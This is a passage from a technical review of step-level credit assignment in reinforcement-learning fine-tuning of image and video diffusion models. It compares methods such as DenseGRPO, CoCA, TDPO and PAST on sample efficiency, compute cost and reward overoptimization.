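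| DRM, uniform credit | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM, Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Step-GRPO had the highest score on all three, but most of the improvement came from DRM. The HPSv3 score rose by 1.12 when DRM scored only the finished images, and by another 0.21 with Step-GRPO. Training on DRM gave a higher HPSv3 score than training on HPSv3 itself, which suggests that the HPSv3 run stopped well short of the reward it could have reached. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

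A separate experiment gives better evidence that DRM can rank similar candidates. Without fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues drew several candidates at every step and always continued with the one DRM scored highest. The HPSv3 score of the finished images was 8.95 with ordinary sampling, 9.02 with two candidates, 9.32 with four and 9.49 with six. Some of the first increase may come from switching to random sampling, but the steady rise with more candidates shows that DRM's rankings contain information about the final image. With six candidates, ImageReward rose from 1.01 to 1.15, and generating an image took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9.

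Step-GRPO also learned faster, reaching the same DRM score as uniform credit in 2.5 times fewer training steps and about 3.5 times less GPU time. Both methods processed 24 samples per step. The comparison uses the DRM score, which Step-GRPO optimises directly at every step.

### Baseline, difference or reward

How training uses a judge's score determines whether the judge changes the objective. TDPO uses the score as a baseline, which leaves the objective unchanged.

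Training can also use the change in the judge's score from before a step to after it. Adding these changes as potential-based shaping leaves the best policy the same, but if each step is credited only with its own change, training depends on an accurate judge. SPO and Step-GRPO also depend on an accurate judge. They compare candidates with each other instead of with the previous state, but they too leave out everything that happens after the comparison.

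The third option is to give the score itself as a reward at every step and sum the rewards. With a fixed judge, this changes the objective, because a trajectory that scores well early gets a higher total reward. It would be less harmful if the judge always matched the value function of the current policy. The expected score would then stay the same from one step to the next, so a step with $t$ rewards still to come would receive $t$ times its true advantage on average. Early steps would get more weight, but the average signal at every step would have the correct sign.

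### Steering the sampler with the judge

Zhong, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Euphonium*, use a judge to change how the generator samples during training. Their method fine-tunes video generators, and its judge is built and trained much like DRM, with copied labels on noisy latents. At each step, the sampler adds a push in the direction that raises the judge's score fastest. In the notation used for Flow-GRPO's sampler, the extra term is

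$$\frac{\sigma_s^2\,\delta}{2\beta}\,\nabla_x D(x_s)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger push. The aim is to find good videos more often than with random noise, so GRPO has better examples to reinforce.

The finished generator runs without the judge, so it has to learn to reproduce the effect of the push. Zhong and colleagues therefore leave the push out when they compute the step probabilities in GRPO's ratio. A pushed step then counts as a random displacement that happened to help, and reinforcing it teaches the network to move that way without the push.

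They write that this forces the generator to absorb the guidance, but the effect depends on the sign of the advantage. Training on a video with a negative advantage moves the network away from the direction of the push, and the advantages in a group sum to zero at every step. If the push affected the network's weights in the same way for every video, its effects would cancel exactly. The network therefore learns mainly the pushes that occur with better-than-average videos. This probably helps when the judge is unreliable. But because the ratio ignores the push, the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the score for unguided videos, so the method can change the objective.

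Zhong and colleagues also add the judge's score to the advantage, which for the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is the normalised final score plus the normalised value of $D(x_t)$. Without the push, this second term would be a baseline with the wrong sign. Promising states tend to lead to good videos, so adding their scores increases the variance, whereas subtracting them would reduce it. With the push, the term also determines how strongly the network learns the guidance in each state. Scoring $x_{t-1}$ instead of $x_t$ would give the step credit for its own result.

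Zhong and colleagues report that Euphonium converged 1.66 times faster than other methods and scored higher on VBench2, a test of video quality. This speedup is for the whole method, so it does not show that the extra term in the advantage helped.

### A bonus for moving away from the noise

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PAST*, add a reward at each step that does not depend on the quality of the image:

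$$(1-\alpha_t)\,\|x_t-x_T\|^2$$

The bonus is based on how far the state has moved from the starting noise. It is meant to speed up denoising so that generation can stop early. The factor $\alpha_t$ is a small network's estimate of how clean the state is, from 0 for noise to 1 for a finished image. PAST ends a trajectory when the state looks clean and related words in the prompt, such as a noun and its adjective, draw the network's attention to the same part of the picture.

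These bonuses do not telescope, because each one depends on the total distance from the noise and not on the change in distance. Two three-step trajectories can start from the same noise and end at the same image but receive different bonuses. If their squared distances from the noise are 2, 6 and 10 for the first and 5, 9 and 10 for the second, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 give total bonuses of 5 and 9.5. The bonus can therefore favour a worse image if its trajectory moves away from the noise sooner.

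Yan and colleagues state that intrinsic rewards, bonuses that do not come from the task itself, usually leave the best policy unchanged. Their theorem contradicts this for PAST, since the formula for the best policy contains the bonus. In the proof, they also split the logarithm of a sum of exponentials into separate parts for the bonus and the final reward, which is not valid in general.

The bonus has no upper limit either. It can grow as a state moves further from the noise in any direction, even one that leads to no recognisable image. Only the KL penalty limits this movement, and PAST multiplies the penalty by $\alpha_t$, so it is weakest in the early steps, where the bonus has the most weight. In one experiment, training with the bonus but without the KL penalty sometimes collapsed.

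The generator learned to do what the bonus rewards. After fine-tuning, its latents had the same spread of values as latents about five steps later in a model trained without the bonus. A fixed copy of the network that estimates cleanness rated the states 0.3 on average at the start of training and 0.6 at the end.

Adding PAST to DDPO cut the time needed to reach an aesthetic score of 6 from 6.67 hours to 2.22. For DPOK, a similar method with a KL penalty, the time fell from 12.65 hours to 4.59. Shorter trajectories explain part of the speedup. In tests, PAST stopped after 31 of 50 steps on average, which would make generation about 1.6 times faster, whereas DDPO reached the target score 3 times faster overall.

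Changing the objective did not make the images worse on the measures Yan and colleagues used. When both models ran all 50 steps and had an aesthetic score of 6.50, PAST had a PickScore of 21.84 and DDPO had 21.72. PAST also scored slightly higher on agreement with the prompt, at 0.312 compared with 0.307.

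## Whether step-level credit saves samples and computing time

The speedups from trained judges are measured in different units: hours for PAST, scored images for TDPO, and both training steps and GPU time for Step-GRPO. Which method looks faster can depend on the unit. Reward per scored image matters most when scoring takes a lot of labor or computing, as when people or a very large model rate the images. Reward per GPU hour (one graphics processor running for an hour) matters most when scoring is quick and denoising takes up most of the time. Reward per iteration, meaning one round of generating, scoring and updating, is easy to plot but a poor measure of efficiency, because one method's iteration may involve several times as much work as another's.

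The gain methods show how much counts in different units can differ. To credit ten denoising steps, they predict and score an image from each of the ten states before the finished image. They also score the finished image, so each trajectory requires 11 scored images instead of one. The table counts the work for 24 ten-step trajectories, excluding the updates.

| Method | Scored images | Network evaluations |
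|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 24 | 240 |
| CoCA | 24 | 240 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 264 | 1,440 |
| DenseGRPO | 264 | 1,560 |

Liao and colleagues measure CoCA's speed by the number of images scored. Savani and colleagues use iterations and elapsed time. Deng and colleagues mostly use training steps, and use GPU time only when they compare ways of predicting the image.

The size of a speedup also depends on the reward chosen as the target. Savani and colleagues' method had its largest lead early in training, so a low target gives a larger speedup than a high one. If one method levels off below the target, the speedup is undefined.

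### More reward from the same images

Because CoCA adds no images or network evaluations, its advantage over DDPO should be about the same in all three units. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liao and colleagues found that CoCA converged 25% to 100% faster per scored image, so it needed 20% to 50% fewer scored images to reach the same reward.

The table compares CoCA with DDPO, TDPO and an equal split of the score among the steps, with separate training runs for each of four rewards. Each cell gives the average reward on training prompts, then on new prompts. HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100.

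| Reward | Untrained | DDPO | Equal split | TDPO | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.57 / 5.63 | 7.11 / 6.83 | 6.97 / 6.77 | 7.30 / 7.27 | 7.58 / 7.41 |
| PickScore | 21.46 / 21.67 | 21.95 / 21.81 | 22.04 / 21.85 | 22.21 / 21.96 | 22.49 / 22.27 |
| ImageReward | 0.92 / 0.53 | 1.38 / 1.01 | 1.25 / 0.89 | 1.44 / 0.94 | 1.69 / 1.32 |
| HPSv2 | 27.37 / 27.69 | 27.95 / 28.44 | 28.22 / 28.37 | 28.30 / 28.61 | 29.08 / 29.15 |

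CoCA scores highest in every row, on both sets of prompts. These results come from a single seed, but the equal split gives a rough idea of how much chance could affect them. If each step receives only its own share, DDPO and the equal split are nearly the same method, so the differences between their scores are mostly chance. On training prompts, CoCA's lead over DDPO is 2.4 to 6 times as large as those differences, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

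If each step also receives the shares of later steps, the equal split gives early steps more credit. It beat DDPO on two rewards and did worse on the other two, so giving early steps more credit did not, on its own, help consistently in that comparison.

The comparison with TDPO is less certain because TDPO may have run with too few updates. Liao and colleagues gave every method TDPO's usual 100 updates per round for the aesthetic reward, but they list only four updates per round for the other three rewards. The aesthetic reward is therefore the fairest test, and CoCA beat TDPO on it by 0.28 on training prompts and 0.14 on new ones.

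Adding CoCA to DanceGRPO made little difference when HPSv2 was the only reward, raising the score from 37.13 to 37.20. When training used HPSv2 and CLIP together, HPSv2 rose from 32.47 to 33.84 and CLIP from 39.70 to 40.96. Liao and colleagues say the gains were larger with two rewards because step-level signals combine several rewards more effectively. However, CoCA multiplies every reward by the same shares, so it can't direct one reward to the early steps and another to the late ones. Both methods may instead have nearly reached their limit on HPSv2 alone, while training on two rewards left more room for a faster-learning method to score higher.

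### Fewer iterations that take longer

Savani and colleagues compared Stepwise-Flow-GRPO with Flow-GRPO in four settings. Three used GenEval prompts, with PickScore, ImageReward or UnifiedReward (a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that rates images from 1 to 5) as the reward. The fourth used PickScore with its own collection of prompts. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed two to three times fewer iterations to reach a given reward, and they estimate that it converged 20% to 40% faster in elapsed time. In plots of reward against elapsed time, it finished clearly ahead in three of the four settings.

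Although the method needs fewer iterations, it scores more images in total. Each iteration scores 11 times as many images, so the total is 3.7 times as high with a third of the iterations and 5.5 times as high with half. The extra scoring matters little with PickScore, which took 2.8 seconds per iteration, but it would rule the method out if people had to rate every image.

The estimate of elapsed time depends on how much longer each iteration takes. Savani and colleagues report an increase in generation time of 1.8 to 2.4 times, but their timings for ImageReward show a larger increase. The table gives seconds per iteration, with Stepwise-Flow-GRPO first and Flow-GRPO second.

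| Reward | Generation | Ratio | Scoring | Generation minus scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 24.4 / 13.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 / 1.4 | 21.6 / 12.3 |
| ImageReward | 29.8 / 7.9 | 3.8 | 8.2 / 0.7 | 21.6 / 7.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 136.1 / 56.0 | 2.4 | 114.6 / 48.8 | 21.5 / 7.2 |

The generation times appear to include scoring. Subtracting the scoring time leaves almost the same figure for Stepwise-Flow-GRPO under all three rewards, as expected, since the choice of reward doesn't affect generation time. For Flow-GRPO, it leaves 7.2 seconds under two rewards but 12.3 seconds under PickScore, so something other than scoring probably slowed the PickScore runs. Generation alone therefore seems to take about three times as long with step-level credit. If Flow-GRPO had also needed 7.2 seconds with PickScore, the first ratio would be 2.8 instead of 1.8.

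These timings omit the update, which is also part of each iteration and should take equally long for both methods. Without it, a third of the iterations at 3.8 times the length would take about 26% more time with ImageReward, which seems to contradict the claimed saving in elapsed time. With updates of about 8 seconds each, however, the total time would fall by 20%. If the method needed half as many iterations rather than a third, the same saving would require updates of about 29 seconds. Both update times are plausible for a large network, so the claimed saving may be real, but the timings alone can't confirm it.

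Savani and colleagues also ran the released code of TempFlow-GRPO at equivalent batch sizes and found their own method about 1.5 times faster per epoch. The advantage probably comes from running work in parallel, because by the counts above their method needs 1,440 network evaluations for 24 trajectories, while TempFlow-GRPO needs 1,120 to train each step on 24 images. Time per epoch also does not determine which method gains more reward per hour.

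These speed tests ran without classifier-free guidance. Without it, the untrained model scores 0.28 on GenEval instead of 0.63. Much of the early improvement may therefore make up for the missing guidance, and the speedup could differ for a generator trained with guidance from the start.

### Two scores for one baseline

In a longer experiment, Savani and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward itself. After 400 GPU hours, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.87. They compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, which they attribute to the original paper, but that figure does not appear in the paper's text or tables. Liu and colleagues report 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, and Deng and colleagues list the same number.

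Most likely, 0.72 is the score on the paper's learning curve at 400 GPU hours, and 0.95 is the score at the end of training. Savani and colleagues label the 0.72 with 400 GPU hours, and Liu and colleagues plot their learning curves against GPU time. The 0.72 is also consistent with a separate Flow-GRPO run by He and colleagues, which was at 0.82 long before it reached 0.95.

If this is correct, the comparison suggests that Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster, but not that it ends with a better model. Savani and colleagues write that the gap widens with extended training, yet Flow-GRPO eventually passed 0.87. Equal GPU hours also do not guarantee equal conditions, because Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 processors, whereas Savani and colleagues used eight A100s and a version of the code they had optimised for speed. Some of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's lead may come from the faster code.

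The baselines also differ in stability. When Savani and colleagues trained on a reward of 80% text accuracy and 20% PickScore, Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 steps while their own method kept improving. Flow-GRPO with its standard sampler also consistently diverged in their UnifiedReward runs. They conclude that step-level credit makes training more stable. But Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on text accuracy alone and raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, so uniform credit does not always fail at this task. Different settings might have kept the baseline stable in Savani and colleagues' tests.

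### Higher scores for more computation

DenseGRPO's main results compare rewards after training, not the time needed to reach a target. Deng and colleagues trained for 4,500 iterations on PickScore, starting from a score of 21.72. Flow-GRPO raised the score by 1.59 points. Adding CoCA's shares to Flow-GRPO made that gain 20% larger, while DenseGRPO's gain was 84% larger than Flow-GRPO's.

DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore with FLUX, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 1024 × 1024 pixels, and with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its advantage is not limited to one generator or resolution.

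Part of this advantage comes from calibrating the noise, although the step-level rewards also helped without it. Deng and colleagues plot both effects against training steps, so their plots leave out the computation needed for calibration before training and for image completions during it. Each round of calibration requires sampling trajectories and completing an image from every state, and changing a noise level by 0.2 takes at least 20 rounds. The completions then continue at every training iteration.

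Longer completions take more computing time. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU hours when DenseGRPO predicted each image in one denoising step, 13 with two steps and 19 with all the remaining steps. Of these three versions, the full completions still gave the highest PickScore for the same GPU time.

Deng and colleagues give no matching GPU-hour figure for Flow-GRPO, but it should take at most about 11 hours, because the one-step version takes about that long and does everything Flow-GRPO does, plus decoding and scoring the predicted images. Training with full completions therefore takes at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as Flow-GRPO. To save computing time, DenseGRPO must reach a given reward in fewer than 58% of Flow-GRPO's iterations. Its higher score after the same number of iterations does not show that it does, because Flow-GRPO could have trained for at least 70% more iterations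 in the same GPU time.

DenseGRPO also moved further from the original model than Flow-GRPO, although both used the same penalty strength. This extra movement probably explains little of DenseGRPO's higher PickScore, because removing the penalty raised Flow-GRPO's score only from 23.31 to 23.41 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### How well the results hold up

How convincing a speedup is depends on the baseline, and Flow-GRPO's scores vary considerably between papers. Tong and colleagues' Flow-GRPO baseline, which uses a weaker KL penalty, has a PickScore 0.71 higher than the 23.31 in Deng and colleagues' comparison. That difference is over half of DenseGRPO's lead. The penalty alone does not seem to explain it, since removing the penalty changed Flow-GRPO's score little. Other training settings can evidently matter almost as much as step-level credit.

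The 23.31 comes from the Flow-GRPO paper. Deng and colleagues used its official code and the same main settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but they don't report how much their scores vary between runs. Savani and colleagues don't report this for their rewards either, although they repeated their timing measurements. The small difference on GenEval between DenseGRPO's 0.97 and CoCA's 0.96 could easily be chance. DenseGRPO's lead of 1.33 on PickScore is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since DenseGRPO also led on other generators.

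The comparison by Deng and colleagues also provides an independent test of CoCA, and the result was positive but modest: 0.32 on PickScore and 0.01 on both GenEval and text accuracy. It is not an exact replication, because they had to adapt CoCA from diffusion to flow matching. This changes how it divides the credit. For a flow-matching model, the similarity between a noisy state and the finished image is roughly

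$$q_s\approx\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}}$$

if the image and the noise have about the same average size. With ten equal steps, the first five then receive 71% of the total credit. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first half of the steps receives only about half. The test therefore supports the general idea of unequal credit more than it supports CoCA's original division.

Three groups separately developed versions of gain-based credit, and each found an improvement over Flow-GRPO. Tong and colleagues' version raised PickScore by 0.71 even over their stronger baseline. This agreement makes a real benefit more likely, but each group tested its own method and may have tuned it more than the baseline.

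The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle whether step-level credit saves samples and computing time. It reports PickScores of 23.1 for DenseGRPO and 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, and GenEval scores of 0.74 and 0.71, but none of these figures match the results in the DenseGRPO paper. It also describes DenseGRPO as predicting images in a single step, the version that did worse than Flow-GRPO.

### Faster training without step-level credit

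Some methods avoid the credit assignment problem altogether, so step-level credit would not be the most efficient choice even if it were much faster than Flow-GRPO. If the reward model is differentiable, training can backpropagate the score's gradient through the denoising steps, as DRaFT and AlignProp did in 2023. The chain rule then gives each step its own signal.

A simplified calculation shows how much information this adds. Suppose the random noise at one step is a list $\xi$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and it changes the score by $h\cdot\xi$. The vector $h$ is the direction in which the noise would raise the score fastest. A policy gradient estimates $h$ by multiplying $\xi$ by the score's deviation from its average. If $T$ steps contribute equally to the variance of the score, the total variance of this estimate is

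$$(dT+1)\,\|h\|^2$$

Perfect step-level credit removes the noise from the other steps and reduces the variance to $(d+1)\,\|h\|^2$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $d$ is 16,384, so with 50 steps perfect credit cuts the variance about fiftyfold. The remaining variance is still 16,385 times $\|h\|^2$, which leaves the right direction very uncertain. These figures are only a rough guide, because how much of the variance reaches the network's weights depends on the network. Differentiating the score gives $h$ directly, with no sampling noise in this example.

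Liao and colleagues point out that reward-gradient methods require a differentiable reward and a lot of memory. These methods can't directly use GenEval's object counts or a text score based on the number of wrong letters, because neither changes smoothly with the image. One version of DRaFT saves memory by differentiating through only the last few steps, but the early steps then get no direct signal about layout.

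PRDP, a method from 2024, works with any reward but does not avoid uniform credit. It trains the generator to predict the difference between the scores of two images from the probabilities of their trajectories. Leaving out its safeguards against large updates, and using the same notation as for DPO with $\gamma=1$, the loss for images $A$ and $B$ is

$$L=\big[CD-(r_A-r_B)\big]^2,\qquad D=\sum_t\big(d_t^A-d_t^B\big)$$

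Its gradient is

$$\nabla L=2C\big[CD-(r_A-r_B)\big]\sum_t\big(g_t^A-g_t^B\big)$$

The bracketed term multiplies every step equally. At the start of training $D$ is zero, so for two independent images the average update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient. PRDP may make training more stable, but it has the same credit assignment problem as DDPO.

Other methods train only on the finished image, so they don't need to assign credit to the steps that produced it. They add fresh noise to the image and train the network to remove it, as in the generator's original training. DiffusionNFT, from 2025, does this with both good and bad images, moving the network towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

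Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three simpler methods that also learn from finished images. One fine-tunes on the best image in each group, another gives better images larger weights, and the third applies a DPO loss to the best and worst images. With the same group size, Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed all three on both PickScore and GenEval, and DPO on newly generated images came second. Discarding the trajectory therefore does not by itself make training more efficient. The comparison somewhat favoured Flow-GRPO, because the alternatives updated the model that generated their training images only every 40 steps, while Flow-GRPO always learned from recent images.

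Perhaps the simplest way to save time is to use fewer denoising steps during training. Flow-GRPO trained more than four times faster with 10 steps instead of 40, a larger time saving than Savani and colleagues estimate for step-level credit. Going down to five steps brought no consistent benefit and sometimes slowed training.

Using fewer steps also reduces the possible benefit of step-level credit. If all steps contribute equally to the score's variance, perfect credit can cut the variance of the updates about 40-fold with 40 steps, but only about 10-fold with 10.

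## Whether step-level credit changes what the model learns

A method that raises the reward faster may also spoil the images sooner. Step-level credit could do this by changing the objective or by speeding up reward hacking.

When the step rewards break the conditions for invariance, the objective changes, and the policy that maximises the training signal is no longer the one that maximises the reward model's score. PAST's distance bonus, for example, rewards the generator for moving away from the noise early, whether or not the finished image scores better. Reward hacking can occur even if the step-level signal represents the reward model's score perfectly, and a generator that learns faster will exploit the reward model's flaws after fewer updates.

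Long training runs with each kind of credit could distinguish these effects. If step-level credit changes the objective, the reward model's score should level off lower than under uniform credit, even while the step-level signal keeps rising. If it only speeds up hacking, the score should climb at least as high while independent measures of quality fall. The cleanest test would use a reward that is itself the goal, such as small file size in the experiments of Black and colleagues. That reward has no flaw to exploit, so if a model fully trained with step-level credit produced larger files than one fully trained with uniform credit, hacking could not be the reason.

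### What DenseGRPO gained and lost

Researchers disagree about which kind of credit encourages reward hacking. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that uniform credit, which repeats the final score at every step, lets the generator find shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward without improving the image. But repetition alone doesn't create this incentive. If training added up the same final score over 50 steps, the total would be 50 times that score, so the same policy would still be best.

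Deng and colleagues suggest instead that DenseGRPO's more precise signal makes the generator more likely to overfit the reward model. They tested their models on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, with several measures they had not used in training. One was DeQA, an image-quality score from a language model trained to rate pictures. The table shows three of these measures for each training reward.

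| Training reward | Measure | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with CoCA | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 3.83 |
| GenEval | Aesthetic | 5.39 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.33 |
| GenEval | ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Text accuracy | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.06 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Text accuracy | Aesthetic | 5.39 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| Text accuracy | ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
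| PickScore | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | Aesthetic | 5.39 | 5.92 | 6.22 | 6.35 |
| PickScore | ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.41 |

DenseGRPO scored lower on DeQA than Flow-GRPO in all three tasks. Its DeQA score fell most after training on GenEval, dropping 0.24 from the untrained model, four times as much as with Flow-GRPO. After training on PickScore, DenseGRPO's DeQA score was about the same as the untrained model's, while Flow-GRPO's was higher. In that task, however, DenseGRPO raised the aesthetic score and ImageReward more than Flow-GRPO did.

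Deng and colleagues acknowledge "slight reward hacking in parts of tasks". They show examples in which training on object counts or text improved accuracy but made the picture worse. They also cite the higher aesthetic score after PickScore training as evidence of robustness. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why DeQA fell at the same time.

Small differences in such tables should be read with caution. When Deng and colleagues rescored Flow-GRPO's released PickScore model with UnifiedReward, they got 3.38 instead of the published 3.66. They suspect an update to the reward model or its software. The 0.04 gap in DeQA on the text task could easily have a similar cause or be due to chance.

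DenseGRPO also reached a higher training reward than Flow-GRPO in every task, which is more consistent with faster reward hacking than with a changed objective that holds the reward down. On both GenEval and PickScore, the higher a method's training reward, the lower its DeQA score, as one would expect if all three methods gave up quality for reward at a similar rate. But these results are for finished models, so they can't show what each model was like earlier in training.

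### Why equal training steps are not a fair comparison

After the same number of training iterations on PickScore, DenseGRPO reached a score of 24.64 and Flow-GRPO reached 23.31. Flow-GRPO's image quality might also have fallen if training had continued until it reached 24.64. Comparing the two after equal iterations therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of reaching a higher score.

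A fairer test would measure the DenseGRPO model's DeQA score at the point in training where its PickScore reached 23.31. If the score were about 4.22, as for Flow-GRPO, the later loss would come from further training. A clearly lower score would mean that step-level credit had harmed image quality more in reaching the same reward. Repeating the test at several reward levels would be best, because damage may appear only late in training.

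The two methods also used the same coefficient $\beta$ for the KL penalty, but this does not make the penalty equally strong. Suppose each of $T$ steps changes the score by an independent amount $d_t$ with standard deviation $s$. Flow-GRPO divides the whole score's deviation by its standard deviation, $s\sqrt T$, while DenseGRPO divides each step's change by $s$. For a given $d_t$, the average signals are

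$$\text{Flow-GRPO: }\frac{d_t}{s\sqrt T}\qquad\qquad \text{DenseGRPO: }\frac{d_t}{s}$$

With ten steps, DenseGRPO's signal is about 3.2 times as strong relative to the penalty as Flow-GRPO's. In this idealised case, DenseGRPO's coefficient of 0.04 for GenEval acts like about 0.013 in Flow-GRPO. Normalisation therefore changes the balance between reward and penalty, even if every gain is exact.

The weaker penalty may explain part of the loss in quality on GenEval. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, removing the penalty lowered DeQA from 4.01 to 2.77, and DenseGRPO's 3.83 falls between the two. Deng and colleagues instead attribute DenseGRPO's larger KL divergence to its calibrated noise levels, which encourage wider exploration and so push the generator further from the original model.

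### Measuring distance from the original model

Another fair test is to compare models at equal KL divergence from the original generator. A policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty reaches its reward with the smallest possible divergence, since a policy with the same reward and less divergence would score higher on that objective. Any divergence above this minimum means that training changed the generator more than was needed to reach that reward.

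The measurement must use the same sampler for both models. For two Gaussian steps with means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and the same noise level $\sigma_t$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Halving the noise level quadruples the KL divergence for the same difference in means. DenseGRPO uses its own noise level at each step, so its KL curve and Flow-GRPO's do not measure quite the same thing.

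Accurate step-level credit should do well in a comparison at equal reward. Suppose each update moves the network's weights by $\mu$ in a useful direction and adds independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. After $N$ updates, the useful movement is $d=N\mu$, and the average squared distance from the original weights is

$$N^2\mu^2+N\sigma^2=d^2+\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

With $\mu=1$, $\sigma^2=100$ and 100 updates, the expected squared distance is 20,000, half of it due to noise. Cutting the noise variance tenfold reduces the total to 11,000 without reducing the useful movement. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the squared distance, so less noisy credit should reach a given reward with less unnecessary change. If a step-level method does worse at equal reward, its speed can't be the reason. More likely causes are biased gains, a different weighting of the steps or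 training settings unrelated to credit.

### The early claim for trained critics

Zhang and colleagues designed TDPO to reduce reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking. They argued that a critic for every denoising step suits the way diffusion models generate images. But they expected the critic's limited capacity to cause primacy bias, in which a network relies too heavily on what it learned early in training.

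To find where primacy bias arises, Zhang and colleagues reset different sets of neurons in the critic during training. Resetting only the dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, made overoptimization worse. Resetting every neuron also made it worse, but by less. They concluded that the bias lies mainly in the active neurons, and their improved method, TDPO-R, resets those at regular intervals.

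It is unclear why the resets help. TDPO uses its critic only as a baseline, so changing the critic does not change the expected gradient before clipping. Resets can affect the generator only indirectly, for example through clipping or the noise in the updates. Slower learning is not a complete explanation. A less accurate critic might slow learning and so delay reward hacking, which would look like an improvement at equal training steps, but a full reset should slow learning at least as much, and it made the results worse.

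### Models compared at equal reward

*Do Less, Achieve More*, a later paper, tests TDPO but not TDPO-R, since it doesn't mention neuron resets. It compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with simple animal prompts, once each model has reached a PickScore of 22 or an aesthetic score of 7. It also tests each method combined with AdaScope, the paper's own method. AdaScope keeps uniform credit but skips updates at the start of the trajectory, while it detects that the image is still unformed, and at the end, once it detects that the reward has stopped improving.

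In each cell of the table, the first figure is for models that reached the PickScore target and the second is for those that reached the aesthetic target. LPIPS measures how different images look from each other, so a higher value means more diversity.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.294 / 0.291 | 0.624 / 0.581 |
| DPOK | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.301 / 0.296 | 0.639 / 0.623 |
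| TDPO | 0.16 / −0.47 | 0.287 / 0.289 | 0.529 / 0.412 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.295 / 0.295 | 0.679 / 0.672 |
| TDPO with AdaScope | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.287 / 0.290 | 0.624 / 0.604 |

TDPO did much worse than DDPO at the same reward. At an aesthetic score of 7, its ImageReward was −0.47, below the 0.92 that Liao and colleagues measured for the model before fine-tuning on animal prompts. Its images were also the least varied. This is evidence against the claim that a critic for each step protects against reward hacking.

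This comparison does not show that the critic caused the damage, because TDPO usually updates the generator much more often than DDPO does. A second comparison in the same paper favors TDPO, though it trained on PickScore with the more varied Pick-a-Pic prompts and did not compare the models at equal reward. TDPO had a higher PickScore than DDPO (22.94 against 21.79) and also did better on ImageReward (0.504 against 0.196), LPIPS (0.635 against 0.629) and several other measures. Perhaps TDPO hacks the reward more easily on a narrow set of prompts, but the two comparisons also differ in other ways.

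The AdaScope results show that the choice of steps can change the model even when the reward is the same. AdaScope raised LPIPS for all four methods and both targets, and it raised ImageReward in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper's explanation is that late updates overfit small details. Alternatively, fewer updates may add less noise to the weights, since DDPO with AdaScope reached both targets in less than half the usual time. But skipping steps can also do harm, since Lee and Ye's half-step version of DDPO seemed to lose both quality and variety.

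Yan and colleagues change the objective on purpose. In the early steps, their method rewards distance from the starting noise, much like PAST. In the middle steps, it uses the reward model's score and encourages exploration, and in the late steps it aims for stable convergence instead of a higher score. They report that, at the same aesthetic score, their images were more varied and closer to the reference images than those of other methods. If this result holds up, changing the objective can bring the generator closer to what people want when the reward model is flawed, though this isn't guaranteed.

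### Other rewards and new prompts

Liao and colleagues claim that CoCA's gains come from better images rather than reward hacking, because scores not used in training also rose. They added CoCA to DanceGRPO and tested both versions with four measures.

| Training reward | Method | HPSv2 | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | DanceGRPO | 37.13 | 35.89 | 22.32 | 6.37 |
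| HPSv2 | With CoCA | 37.20 | 36.66 | 22.47 | 6.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | DanceGRPO | 32.47 | 39.70 | 21.98 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | With CoCA | 33.84 | 40.96 | 22.40 | 6.21 |

The first two rows happen to be close to a test at equal reward, because their HPSv2 scores differ by only 0.07. CoCA improved agreement with the prompt, measured by CLIP, and slightly improved PickScore, while the aesthetic score hardly changed. These results show no sign that CoCA damages the images. With two training rewards, both the training rewards and the two untrained measures rose, so this comparison is less informative.

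HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from CLIP, so they may well give higher scores to the same artificial features. An increase in PickScore after training on HPSv2 is therefore weaker evidence of better images than an increase in a measure not based on CLIP would be.

CoCA also led DDPO on new prompts. On PickScore, it kept 58% of its improvement on prompts with new animals, while DDPO kept 29%. But on HPSv2, DDPO's improvement was larger on new prompts than on training prompts, and CoCA's was smaller. These results test whether learning carries over to new prompts, but they can't rule out reward hacking, because the same reward model scores both sets. A style that inflates scores for pictures of cats may also inflate them for pictures of snails.

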